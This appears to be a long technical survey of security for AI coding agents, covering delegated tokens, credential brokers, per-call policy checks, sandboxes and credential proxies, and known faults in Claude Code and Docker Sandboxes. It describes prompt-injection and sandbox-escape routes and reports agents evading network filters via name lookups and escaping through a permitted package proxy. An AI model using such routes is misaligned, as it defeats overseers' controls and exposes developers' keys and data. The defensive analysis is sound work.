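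Cancelling a job should also cancel every token issued under it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cases in which a worker tried to act after its parent task had ended. DelegateGuard blocked all five, but a simple list of permitted destinations allowed them because the destinations were still on the list.

The rule compares each grant only with the one above it, so it can't correct a first grant that was too broad. With a minimal first grant, none of the researchers' 45 standard attacks succeeded. When they added one unnecessary external address to that grant "for convenience", 30 succeeded.

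### A delegation broker in 160 lines

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) combines several of these limits in a broker, a program of about 160 lines of Python that sits between agents and their tools. Each agent first proves its identity to the broker. When one agent delegates to another, the broker exchanges the first agent's token for a new one that has a narrower scope, expires quickly and is tied to the second agent's identity. The broker decides whether to allow each tool call without using a language model. It checks the token's signature, whether the token has been revoked, who is presenting it and what it permits.

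For comparison, they wrote a default system in which every agent shares one broad bearer token and the model decides which actions to allow. They ran four scripted threats against both:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Default system | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Steers an agent into misusing its authority | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Token theft | Uses a stolen token from elsewhere | Succeeds | Blocked |
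| Privilege escalation | Makes an agent acquire or use permissions its task doesn't need | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Compromised sub-agent | Takes over an agent with too much authority | Succeeds | Blocked |

The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a limit from a token or using an expired token. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens the researchers generated. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 under the default system. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

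A scripted test like this can prove that a check exists and catches the case its author had in mind. The default system was bound to fail, because Dantuluri and Sundi built it without the checks they were testing. They found better evidence that real systems have the same gap by running LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of these three popular frameworks for building agents limits an agent's authority by default.

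The "blocked" result for the confused deputy depends on what the developer granted. The broker checks whether the agent's token permits an action, not whether the developer wanted it. If her grant had included deletion, the broker would have approved the stranger's deletion, as the proxy did. The scripted misuse must therefore have fallen outside the grant. Similarly, the average of 1.5 actions only measures the size of the tasks the researchers delegated.

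One attack succeeded, in which the attacker could present the victim's identity as well as the stolen token. Binding a token to its holder is therefore only as reliable as the system that identifies holders. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. They did not run the broker with a live model or test whether it would interpret calls to real tools correctly.

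Tran-Truong and colleagues separate these two kinds of evidence more clearly. They describe their 45 standard attacks as a test of whether the code follows its specification, because any correct version would block them. They then wrote 26 more attacks, including four families in which the attacker stays within the authority already granted. Three of the 26 leaked data, all through a public code-review comment that the agent had permission to write. They prove that any check that ignores a message's content must allow some leaks of this kind.

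### Ganesan's passkey for agents

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would replace the developer's bearer token with a key that never leaves secure hardware. He models it on passkeys, which people use to log in to websites. A passkey works only for the site that created it, and the browser identifies the site, so the passkey won't work on a fake site even if the user believes it is real. Ordinary passkeys need a person to approve each login, which doesn't suit an agent working alone.

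He finds four recurring failures in past incidents and offers a remedy for each:

| Failure class | Remedy in the design |
|---|---|
| Any program near the agent can read its secrets, and they work from anywhere | Keys stay in a security chip, one for each agent and service |
| Safeguards run inside the agent they should restrain | A separate program makes the checks |
| Credentials permit too much for too long | A person signs a mandate that lists permitted services, actions and an expiry date |
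| Services can't distinguish an agent's actions from its owner's | Each action leaves a signed record that links it to the person responsible |

To set it up for GitHub, the developer would read a plain-language version of the mandate and sign it with her own passkey. When the agent later tries to open a pull request, the program that launched it reads GitHub's address from the live connection, so the model can't supply a different one. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs it. GitHub checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

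The mandate can also list actions that need fresh approval. If the agent tried to delete the repository, the authenticator would send a description of that exact action to the developer's phone. Her signature would cover only that deletion, and nobody could reuse it for another.

Ganesan has not built the full system. He compared the design with five real incidents and judged that it would have blocked three and contained two. One of the three is Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole publishing tokens and used them to put copies of itself into its victims' software packages. The design would have required a person to approve every new release and would have prevented the worm from copying the keys to another machine.

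Some of these judgements depend on favourable conditions. Ganesan expects the design to block the Nx attack, in which malicious packages searched developers' machines for credentials, because the disk would hold none. That would be true only if every service the developer uses had adopted the design or moved its keys off the disk. He also expects the design to contain the GitHub leak, because the mandate would list the permitted repositories. But if the developer's job needed both a private repository and a public one, the mandate would list both, and the agent could still copy private data into the public one.

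The hardware also stops a thief from copying a key, but not necessarily from using it. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature. The authenticator is meant to serve only processes it launched, but an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check. Ganesan suggests running agents in lightweight virtual machines, which would make this design depend on isolation too.

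### Checking each call before it runs

A token usually describes a kind of action, but the harm may depend on the details of a particular call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes between giving an agent a refund tool and authorising a particular refund to a particular account. He examined LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks the values in each call against a policy by default.

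His own system, ScopeGate, makes that check. The operator lists permitted values for sensitive fields, such as the accounts that may receive money, and sets a maximum payment. ScopeGate refuses a call if a sensitive field contains a value not on its list, if the payment exceeds the maximum, or if the check itself fails.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that instead checks tool calls for signs of danger. Aegis, which is unrelated to the router relay of the same name, attaches to the software library that an agent uses to contact its model. When the model requests a tool call, Aegis pauses the agent and extracts all the text in the call's arguments, including nested text. It compares the text with 22 patterns associated with known attacks, then applies the operator's policies. It can allow the call, block it, or hold it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

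Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' collection. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing the word OR, which attackers often use to make a query return more than it should. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls.

But the patterns match suspicious text, and a request to delete a repository may contain none. Aegis could let the stranger's request through unless the operator has written a policy for deletions or Aegis flags the tool's name as risky. It also can't check a call that doesn't pass through its library.

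### Forty-eight known attacks and one persistent attacker

Yuan and colleagues drew their 48 attacks from published techniques, and the 22 patterns target the same kinds of technique, so a perfect score shows that Aegis detects attacks its designers already knew about. The researchers acknowledge that it may miss new variants.

A perfect score on 48 attacks also gives less assurance than it appears to. If the attacks were a random sample of everything Aegis might face, that score would still be compatible with missing about 6% of all attacks, at the 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, so that estimate doesn't apply. An attacker can read the open-source code, find a phrasing that none of the patterns covers and use it every time.

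Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of failure into a large one. If each variant independently has a chance *p* of getting through, the probability that at least one of *n* variants succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A filter that misses 1% of variants has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. A real attacker would probably do better, because they can use each refusal as a clue about what to change.

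Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attacks and then with another language model as the attacker. The fixed attacks exposed a fault in an earlier version, which refused payments greater than the maximum. An attacker could get past that check by entering "not a number", a special value that a computer never treats as greater than anything. None of the 48 attacks got past the final version. The language model then attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and was told the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Mellafe Zuvic calls this evidence that ScopeGate held against one attacker with a limited budget, not a general proof.

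ScopeGate has an advantage that doesn't depend on the test scores. An attacker can get past a list of suspicious patterns with any harmful request it omits, whereas a list of approved accounts blocks him unless his own account is on it.

### Services that offer only broad keys

Limits on credentials work best when the service enforces them, but many services offer only coarse limits. Stripe lets customers restrict a key to certain operations, but Mellafe Zuvic notes that this doesn't authorise each transaction individually. Other services issue a single key that can do everything.

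Supporters reply that a broker can add the missing limits. Ganesan's design would use one to hold old-style tokens for services that don't support anything better. CapSeal's broker already restricts an agent to particular kinds of request, whatever the underlying key permits. This would stop the agent from deleting the repository, but anyone who steals the key from the broker still gets all its permissions, which is why Corvic's risk scores for excessive permissions improve only slightly. The operator also has to understand the service well enough to know which requests are dangerous.

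### Approvals that nobody reads

A person can catch a deletion that every automatic check allows, but only if she reads the request. Ganesan concedes that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve requests out of habit, and that his design needs studies with real users. At Aegis's false-positive rate, a job with 200 similar calls would produce two or three false alarms. A developer who has approved dozens of harmless queries may not read the next one closely.

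Many users appear to avoid approvals altogether. Most of the Codex sessions that passed through the decoy routers described earlier ran in a mode that let the agent act without asking. People who use poorly secured routers may be less careful than most, so the share among other users could be lower.

The usual reply is to prompt the user less often. Ganesan would limit prompts to actions named in the mandate, such as publishing a package, and let the agent do routine work without interruption. This is sensible for actions that are rare, serious and easy to describe. "Delete this repository" meets all three conditions, and a developer who had only asked for a test fix would probably notice it. A pull request with a subtle back door is harder to catch, because the prompt would look the same as one for a genuine fix.

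### Policies that cannot foresee the task

The third objection is that nobody knows exactly what an agent will need before it starts. AgentCap measures this problem in the most detail. It issues a token for each call only if the call fits a written policy, and it checks whether sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a trusted source. CaMeL and FIDES track the origin of data more extensively.

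Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases containing hidden instructions meant to divert the agent. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, attacks succeeded in 45.6% of cases without AgentCap and 5.1% with it. With the newer GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.2% to zero. Across AgentDojo and a second benchmark, the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed was 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points lower with AgentCap.

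These results probably understate how much a policy interferes with tasks its developer didn't foresee. The AgentDojo policies were based partly on descriptions of the benchmark's own tasks, whereas a developer has to write a policy before she knows what she'll ask the agent to do next month. The comparison with Progent, which has a model write a policy when each task begins, suggests how much this matters. With GPT-4o, agents using Progent completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% under AgentCap. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because the model had not anticipated the values in them.

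A refusal can also have lasting effects. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after each refusal. Three refusals in a row reduce it to 0.27, which is low enough for AgentCap to revoke all the agent's tokens. An honest agent with an unusual job could therefore lose access after three reasonable requests that its policy didn't cover.

Supporters answer that a refusal need not end the job. AgentCap returns the reason for refusing a call, so the agent can look for a permitted alternative. The agent could also ask for more authority, as it does under CapSeal. But Mellafe Zuvic warns against letting a model write or expand its own policy, because text that can corrupt the agent's request can also corrupt the policy. He would exclude model output from policies entirely, while Aegis lets operators use a model to help draft them. If a person has to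 approve each extension instead, the developer gets another prompt on their phone for every task the policy did not provide for.

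## Does everything the agent sends pass through the interceptor?

The interceptor can check only the requests that reach it. If the agent's programs have even one unchecked route out, they can use it to send source code, customer records and any real keys left on the machine anywhere. They still can't get a key held in a credential proxy by going around the proxy.

Vendors often claim that there is no route around the interceptor. When Anthropic introduced network isolation for Claude Code, it said this "ensures that Claude can only connect to approved servers". That is a promise of complete mediation, Anderson's first requirement. Such promises have failed because builders overlooked a route or because the check parsed a request incorrectly.

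### Commands that start other programs

A hook in the scaffold checks the command that starts a test suite, but not the programs that the tests start. Ghosh points out that Tracekit Box records a script that runs a hundred commands as one approved command, plus whatever those commands tried to send out.

*Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, makes the same distinction. Claude Code checks permission rules against the text of a command before it runs. The sandbox restricts the running process and any processes it starts, so it still applies if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

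Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. Some shell commands also have to run outside the sandbox. On a Mac, GitHub's command-line tool, a common way to open a pull request, may be unable to verify encrypted connections inside the sandbox, so Anthropic advises users to list it as an exception. An employer can require its developers to use the sandbox but can't stop them from adding exceptions.

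Exceptions can also arise during a job. If the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude may ask the user to let it run the command outside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead Claude Code to run something without the sandbox.

The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, avoided this risk. The whole agent ran in a virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. But any fault while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop to the host. It also moved locally installed MCP servers there, partly because some of them need to reach other programs on the host. The virtual machine's network controls no longer apply to those servers.

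A check also has to be running before anything it is supposed to check. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that a project's files could run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. And if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. When an agent is working overnight, nobody is there to read the warning. A setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead.

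### Proxy settings that programs can ignore

The environment variables that direct web traffic to a credential proxy don't force programs to use it. Each program makes its own connections, so malicious code can ignore the variables.

Earlier sandboxes had a similar weakness. In *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, Jain and Sekar describe tools that put their checks in the standard library through which Unix programs usually make system calls. These tools were fast and easy to build, but a program could avoid the checks by calling the kernel directly. Jain and Sekar therefore considered the approach unsuitable for security.

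Proxy settings become reliable when the sandbox has no other route to the network. Tracekit Box sets the same proxy variables for every command, but they only tell programs that follow them where to send traffic. A program that ignores them can't bypass the proxy because the micro-VM has no network card.

| Route | Hook in the scaffold | Proxy settings alone | Sandbox whose only exit is the proxy |
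|---|---|---|---|
| Command the model requests | Checked | Not checked | Checked only when it connects |
| Connection by a program that follows the settings | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| Connection by a program that ignores them | Missed | Missed | Blocked |
| Name lookup | Missed | Usually missed | Blocked, if the proxy does the lookups |
| Local socket shared with the sandbox | Missed | Missed | Missed, without a separate rule |
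| MCP server running on the host | Checked when the model calls it | Checked if the server follows the settings | Missed |

### Lookups, other protocols and local sockets

Before a program connects to a server by name, it normally asks a name server for the address. That query can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so the lookup itself can send a message to an outsider before any check on the connection. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a restricted training environment had used name lookups, which the network filter did not cover, to reach an outside chatbot.

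Web proxies also don't handle traffic that uses other protocols, such as SSH for remote logins, clock synchronisation, and QUIC, a newer way to carry web traffic. A sandbox has to block or check each of these. Blocking is simpler but stops some tools from working. Ghosh says that Tracekit Box doesn't yet support SSH.

Local sockets don't use the network, and the program at the other end may have powers that the agent lacks. Anthropic warns that sharing Docker's control socket with Claude Code's sandbox effectively gives the agent access to the host. On Linux, the filter that blocks local sockets is optional, and users may have to install it separately. Someone who monitored only network traffic would not notice that the filter was missing.

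An agent can also get out through a service it is allowed to use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had left their restricted environment through a permitted package proxy. Ghosh warns that the public module proxy for the Go programming language can relay a developer's data to other sites. Tracekit Box can't prevent this if the operator has allowed that proxy, so Ghosh's only remedy is a shorter allowlist.

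### When the check and the system disagree

An interceptor can receive every request and still fail if it interprets one differently from the system that carries it out. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes how this happened repeatedly in Janus, a sandbox he helped build. When a program made a sensitive system call, a small addition to the kernel paused the call while a separate policy program decided whether to allow it. The policy program and the kernel interpreted the call separately, and their interpretations sometimes differed.

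One Janus policy allowed a web server to accept traffic on port 80 over TCP, which then carried all web pages, but not over UDP, a simpler protocol. Programs refer to their open connections by number, so Janus kept a table of which protocol each number stood for. But Janus didn't update the table when a program used a system call to reassign a number. A hostile program could therefore make the table out of date and get Janus to approve a UDP connection as if it were TCP.

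Experienced Unix programmers had written this code, and several other people had read it without noticing the mistake. The team found it only when they rewrote the code several years later. They fixed it by querying the kernel for the protocol each time.

File names caused similar trouble. The same name can refer to different files depending on which folder the program is working in and where any links point. Janus at first interpreted file names itself and sometimes got them wrong. Garfinkel's team then had the kernel interpret them, which also removed several hundred lines from the policy program.

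A correct interpretation of a request can become outdated before the kernel acts on it. For example, one part of a program could request a harmless file, and another part could change the file name in memory after Janus approved it, so that the kernel opened a different file. Janus prevented this by copying the name into protected memory before checking it, but related timing problems remained. Janus also couldn't support multithreaded programs, which would exclude much of the software a coding agent uses today.

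Garfinkel also tells builders to look for indirect routes. Suppose one sandboxed program can read private data but can't use the network, and another can use the network but can't read the data. If they share a local socket, the first can pass the data to the second, which can send it out without either program violating its own policy. A coding agent and a helper agent with different permissions could do the same through a shared folder.

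Refusing a request can be dangerous too. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD background programs that tried to give up administrator rights and, if the attempt failed, ignored the error and carried on with full rights. A sandbox that blocked the attempt would have made them less safe.

One of his remedies was to have a trusted program carry out the request, so that the untrusted program can't change it between the check and the action. Network proxies already do this, but they still have to interpret the hostnames they receive, and they can interpret them differently from the operating system.

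### Two faults in Claude Code's network sandbox

Claude Code's network sandbox is meant to send all outgoing traffic through a proxy on the user's machine, which checks each hostname against an allowlist. By April 2026, researchers had found two serious faults in the sandbox.

One flaw involved an empty allowlist. A user who permits no domains presumably wants no network access, but the sandbox treated the empty list as no restriction and let commands connect anywhere. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a security advisory, places the fault in sandbox-runtime, the library that provides the sandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the severity as low, at 1.8. That seems too low for the affected users, who chose the strictest setting and got no network restriction.

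In the other fault, the filter and the operating system read the same hostname differently, a mismatch like those Garfinkel described. The filter could therefore approve one destination while the connection went to another. Security researcher Aonan Guan reported the fault to Anthropic on 3 April 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. He argued that an attacker could combine it with prompt injection to steal credentials, though the article mentions no actual theft.

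Such a theft would not have needed a second fault in the sandbox. By default, sandboxed commands can read the user's SSH keys, cloud credentials and inherited environment variables. Unless the user had changed the defaults, only the network filter stopped a malicious script from sending the keys away.

| | Empty allowlist | Misread hostname |
|---|---|---|
| Present in Claude Code from | 20 October 2025 | 20 October 2025 |
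| Fixed | 26 November 2025 | 31 March 2026 (Anthropic) or April 2026 (Guan) |
| First safe version | sandbox-runtime 0.0.16 | Claude Code 2.1.88 (Anthropic) or 2.1.90 (Guan) |
| CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability | Assigned to the library | None reported |

The sources disagree about whether the hostname fault affected Claude Code versions 2.1.88 and 2.1.89. VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* gives Guan's range of affected versions as 2.0.24 to 2.1.89. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the fault in a public code change on 27 March and included the fix in version 2.1.88 four days later.

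Anthropic's account is easier to check because anyone can inspect the public change. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) gives the same dates but takes them from SecurityWeek, so it isn't independent confirmation. By either account, the fault lasted more than five months, and version 2.1.90 no longer has it.

Guan and Anthropic also disagree about disclosure. Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate, saying its own team had already found and fixed the fault. Guan objects that the release notes didn't mention the fault and that it has no CVE number. He also thinks the CVE for the empty-allowlist fault didn't help much, because its entry names a library that most Claude Code users have never heard of.

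Anthropic's claim about the timing and Guan's claim about the lack of notice can both be right. Notice matters most to cautious teams that pin their software versions, as many have reason to do after the attack on LiteLLM. These teams may stay on a faulty version until someone gives them a reason to update.

In its account of containment, Anthropic writes that virtual machines, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, while its own allowlist proxy failed. The failure it describes was in Cowork, where the proxy correctly recognised an approved address but an attacker could use that address to receive files, so complete mediation would not have prevented the leak.

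### How Tracekit Box checks a connection

Tracekit Box is an attempt to close the remaining network routes as well. When a program in the micro-VM requests an encrypted connection to a named service, the proxy on the host handles it in this order:

1. The proxy looks for the name on the allowlist. If it isn't there, the signer and then a person must approve the request before the proxy looks up the address, because the lookup could itself carry data out.
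2. The proxy looks up the name once, on the host.
3. It refuses addresses that belong to the host, a private network or a cloud metadata service, from which programs on a rented machine can obtain credentials. It does so even if the name is on the allowlist.
4. If the name was on the allowlist, the signer now decides whether to permit the connection.
5. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked, without looking up the name again.
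6. The program's first message states which server it wants. The proxy forwards the message only if that name matches the one in the original request, and refuses it if the name is encrypted.

A domain's owner can change its address between the check and the connection, a timing problem like the one in Janus. Reusing the checked address prevents this. Approved names also need checking, because one might point to an internal address. As of March 2026, Docker's sandbox documentation said that hosts the user had explicitly allowed skipped the check to save time.

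Ghosh also tests for disagreements of the kind Garfinkel found. One of his fuzz targets reads the first message of an encrypted connection in three ways and checks that all three produce the same server name. Another checks that the proxy refuses a forbidden address however the program writes it. Two of the nine faults he found by fuzzing were gaps in the address rules that ordinary tests with well-formed addresses could easily have missed.

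Domain fronting can defeat the server-name check. The outer name on an encrypted connection may belong to an approved service while the encrypted request inside asks for a different site on the same hosting network. Ghosh lists domain fronting among the weaknesses that Tracekit Box closes, but the proxy can't compare the two names without decrypting the connection, and by default it decrypts only connections to services for which it holds a key. Anthropic warns of a similar weakness in Claude Code's built-in proxy, which relies on the hostname that the program supplies.

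An operator can have Tracekit Box decrypt all web traffic, but this breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate. On a rented cloud machine, the host's public address often isn't visible from the machine itself, so the operator has to add it to the list of forbidden addresses by hand. Otherwise an agent with permission to connect to that address could reach services on its own host.

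### Testing the whole deployment

In principle, a micro-VM without a network card settles much of the dispute, because it leaves only a few exits to inspect. But the code at those exits may have errors, and a user may have opened another exit for convenience. Most of the evidence so far, including Ghosh's scripted attacks, comes from the people who built the systems.

Pirch and colleagues provide some independent evidence. They evaluated OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the code that restricted access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed untrusted input. An attacker who took over that input-processing code might therefore be able to disable the restriction. The researchers left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, so the results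 may not apply to the developer's set-up.

Independent attacks on complete deployments would do the most to settle the question. The testers should attack the scaffold, sandbox, proxy and MCP servers together, with the default settings and the exceptions that real users add. They should include a capable agent and give it plenty of time. They also need to plant bait data and watch for it from outside, because the interceptor's log can't record traffic that bypassed it. They would have to repeat the tests after major updates, which can introduce new faults.

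One successful escape would prove that complete mediation had failed in that version and configuration. A failed attempt would prove less because, as Anderson's panel warned, it leaves the system's security unknown. A failed attempt would still be more reassuring if the sandbox had three exits, each with short code that outsiders had read line by line, than if it had a long list of exceptions.

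## Does the key go only where it was meant to go?

A proxy can receive every request an agent sends and still send a key to the wrong server. Destination binding, which limits each key to named services, is meant to prevent this. For the developer's GitHub token, the rule might be "only api.github.com". Enforcing it takes more than a simple lookup, because the rule has several parts and the right answer can change after the proxy has checked it.

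### What a binding has to fix

| Part of the rule | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Service | A rule that covers every address under a cloud provider's domain also covers servers that the provider's other customers run |
| Port | A different program may be listening on another port of the same machine, or the connection may be unencrypted |
| Position in the request | The proxy may put the real token in a pull request description, where anyone can read it |
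| Account | The key may open a different account from the one its owner had in mind |

It is easy to overlook which account a key opens, because the proxy sends the same string to the same host whichever account it is. SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse* describes a case at Docker Hub, where developers publish container images. An attacker could create an account, generate a token for it, convert the account into an organisation and name a victim as the owner. Docker Hub then transferred the token to the victim without changing the token's secret, so the attacker could use it to log in as the victim. Docker fixed the fault within four hours of a report on 30 September 2026 and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. No proxy could have repaired this fault, which was in the service, but a proxy could detect that one of its own keys had moved to another account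 by regularly checking with the service which account the key belongs to.

A binding also has to survive three kinds of change:

- **A redirect.** The service may reply that the client should go to another address. If the program in the sandbox follows the redirect, the proxy receives a new request and can apply the rule again. If the proxy follows it on the program's behalf, it has to remove the key first, unless the rule also permits the new host.
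- **A changed address.** A hostname may start pointing to a different machine. On an encrypted connection, the proxy checks the service's certificate, which an impostor at the new address shouldn't have. An unencrypted connection has no such protection.
- **A changed configuration.** Someone may edit the list of destinations, or install an add-on that brings its own.

### An approved kit with a new destination

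Docker Sandboxes did not repeat the check after a configuration change. Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a micro-VM, and a proxy on the host replaces a placeholder with the real key. On 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs disclosed a flaw that let an attacker obtain real keys without escaping from the micro-VM. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, the attack needed one genuine approval from the developer and a later update to a kit, a packaged agent configuration often written by a third party.

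When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive her key. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that on later runs, Docker checked only whether she had approved the service and ignored the recorded domains. Even if she had approved her Anthropic key only for Anthropic's address, whoever controlled the kit could publish an update that named a different server, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking her again.

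Version 0.43.0 introduced the fault, and Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released on the day of the disclosure. Thirteen built-in integrations shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. According to PCQuest, the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential, so the evidence that the other 12 were vulnerable seems to be that they share the same code. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Endor Labs rated the severity 8.2 out of 10. That seems reasonable for a fault that exposed the keys the product was supposed to protect, although the attacker first had to get a developer to install and approve a kit.

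PCQuest adds that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims would have had trouble noticing an attack. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) notes that the logs did not record the proxy adding a key to the request. An administrator searching them afterwards would have found an ordinary permitted connection.

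A normal bill doesn't prove that keys are safe either. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who planted decoy keys in 300 public container images. Bots first used the Amazon keys in the first 100 images after a median of 51 seconds. The OpenAI keys received a few calls after each image went up, then none for several weeks. About a month after the last image went up, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which emptied its account. The researchers suspect that thieves test keys immediately and hold them for resale. A developer who ran third-party kits on an affected version of Docker Sandboxes should therefore replace her keys without waiting for an unusual charge. No bots used the decoy keys with restricted permissions to buy model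 output, which supports limiting what each key can do.

Docker's fix limits the proxy to destinations the user approved and requires separate approvals for API keys and OAuth credentials. If an approval lists no destination, version 0.55.0 treats the approval as missing. Claude Code's sandbox had instead treated an empty allowlist as permission to connect anywhere.

In an earlier fault in the same product, Docker also made the right decision once and then failed to enforce it later. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, when it created a sandbox's network but did not restore the block after Docker's background program restarted. A separate network allowlist that kits could not edit would have been a useful second barrier against the key theft, because it would have stopped the proxy from reaching the attacker's server.

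### Keys that come back in the reply

Even if the key reaches only the right service, the service may send it back. Some services have a debugging page that repeats each request's headers, and an error message may quote a rejected token. If the proxy passes such a reply along unchanged, the real key enters the agent's prompt. An attacker who knew of such a page on an approved host could steer the agent to it. None of the echo services that Kenney and colleagues tested was on an approved host, so their probes did not cover this route.

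A proxy can search each reply for the key and remove it, but this is harder than it sounds. The service may compress the reply or encode the key, and the reply may arrive in pieces with the key split between two of them. While fuzzing Tracekit Box, Ghosh found three faults in this search, all of which he has fixed:

- The proxy did not search replies with a status code below 100, which no normal service sends.
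- The marker that replaced a key could combine with the text around it to spell the key again.
- If one secret contained another, parts of it could survive when the reply arrived in pieces.

A search for known keys also can't find a token that the service has only just issued, such as one from an OAuth login. Docker's proxy replaces such tokens with placeholders, but a proxy can do this only if it knows which of each service's replies contain new credentials, and where. A change to the reply format could break this. Replies may also contain signed URLs, which let anyone who has them fetch a private file for a limited time. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing these from logs, as with keys.

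### Tracekit Box's rules and their costs

Tracekit Box has some of the strictest published rules for where a key may go, and each has a practical cost.

| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| The owner lists exact hostnames for each key, with no wildcards | She has to find every host a tool uses, such as both github.com and api.github.com |
| Each key may go in only one header | Services that expect the key in the path, the query string or the body don't work |
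| The proxy blocks the placeholder and the real key everywhere else in traffic it can read | An innocent request that quotes the placeholder fails |
| The proxy removes the key from replies | Compressed replies, partial downloads and WebSocket connections are unavailable for these services |
| The proxy decrypts all traffic to services that receive a key | Programs that accept only a particular certificate fail, and the rest have to use HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web protocol |

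If the model pasted the crash output into the pull request description, for example, Tracekit Box would refuse the request. The agent would only have to remove the placeholder and try again.

Tracekit Box searches replies for the real key in its plain form and in four encodings: those used in web addresses and in JSON (a common data format), hexadecimal and base64. It would miss a key that a service returned in another form, such as backwards. When it removes a key from a reply, it keeps the text the same length so that the reply's stated size remains correct. Tracekit Box also refuses to start a job if a file in the copied project, an environment value or a command line already contains one of the keys.

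Each time the proxy adds a key, it records the key's name and the host in the signed log, but not the key's value. It also records each blocked attempt. Docker's users could have checked a log like that to see whether an unfamiliar server had received their keys.

Two of Ghosh's end-to-end checks tested these rules. In one, a test server received the real value in the permitted header while the micro-VM held only the placeholder. In the other, the proxy refused the same placeholder in a different header. Neither check involved a changed configuration or an unencrypted connection. His guarantee for secrets specifies the host and the header. A separate allowlist limits the ports, and by default it permits both port 443 and the unencrypted port 80. An owner would want to confirm that the proxy never adds a key to an unencrypted request.

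It also matters who writes the rules. Tracekit Box can read its settings from a file at the root of the project, and that file may list both the keys to use and the hosts that can receive them. An agent can't change the file without the developer's explicit consent. But a stranger's repository might already contain such a file, so the developer should read it before starting a job there.

### Logins that a header swap cannot handle

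Many services don't accept a key in a header at all.

| Login method | Why swapping a placeholder fails | What the proxy has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request, as in Amazon's cloud | The program uses the key to compute a signature and sends only the signature | Check the request and sign it again with the real key |
| Client certificate | The program proves that it holds a private key while setting up the connection, before it sends any header | Hold the private key and set up the connection itself |
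| Database password | Databases use their own protocols, and many never send the password itself | Support each database's protocol |
| OAuth refresh | The refresh token usually travels in the body, sometimes to a different host, and the reply contains a new token | Know both hosts and capture the new token |
| Any key, in a program that pins certificates | The program rejects the proxy's certificate, so the proxy can't read the request | Nothing, unless someone can change the program |

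Some of these methods make a misdirected request less dangerous. Amazon's signatures cover the hostname and the time, so a server that received a signed request by mistake couldn't use the signature elsewhere, and the signature would soon expire. A misdirected bearer token lets the recipient do everything the token permits. So the logins that are hardest for a proxy to support are often the ones where a wrong destination does the least harm. The proxy still has to restrict what it signs, or a manipulated agent can get any request signed.

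A database login authenticates the whole connection, so a proxy that only supplies the password can't control the queries that follow. The most important limits are then the host and port the password is bound to and the permissions of the database account.

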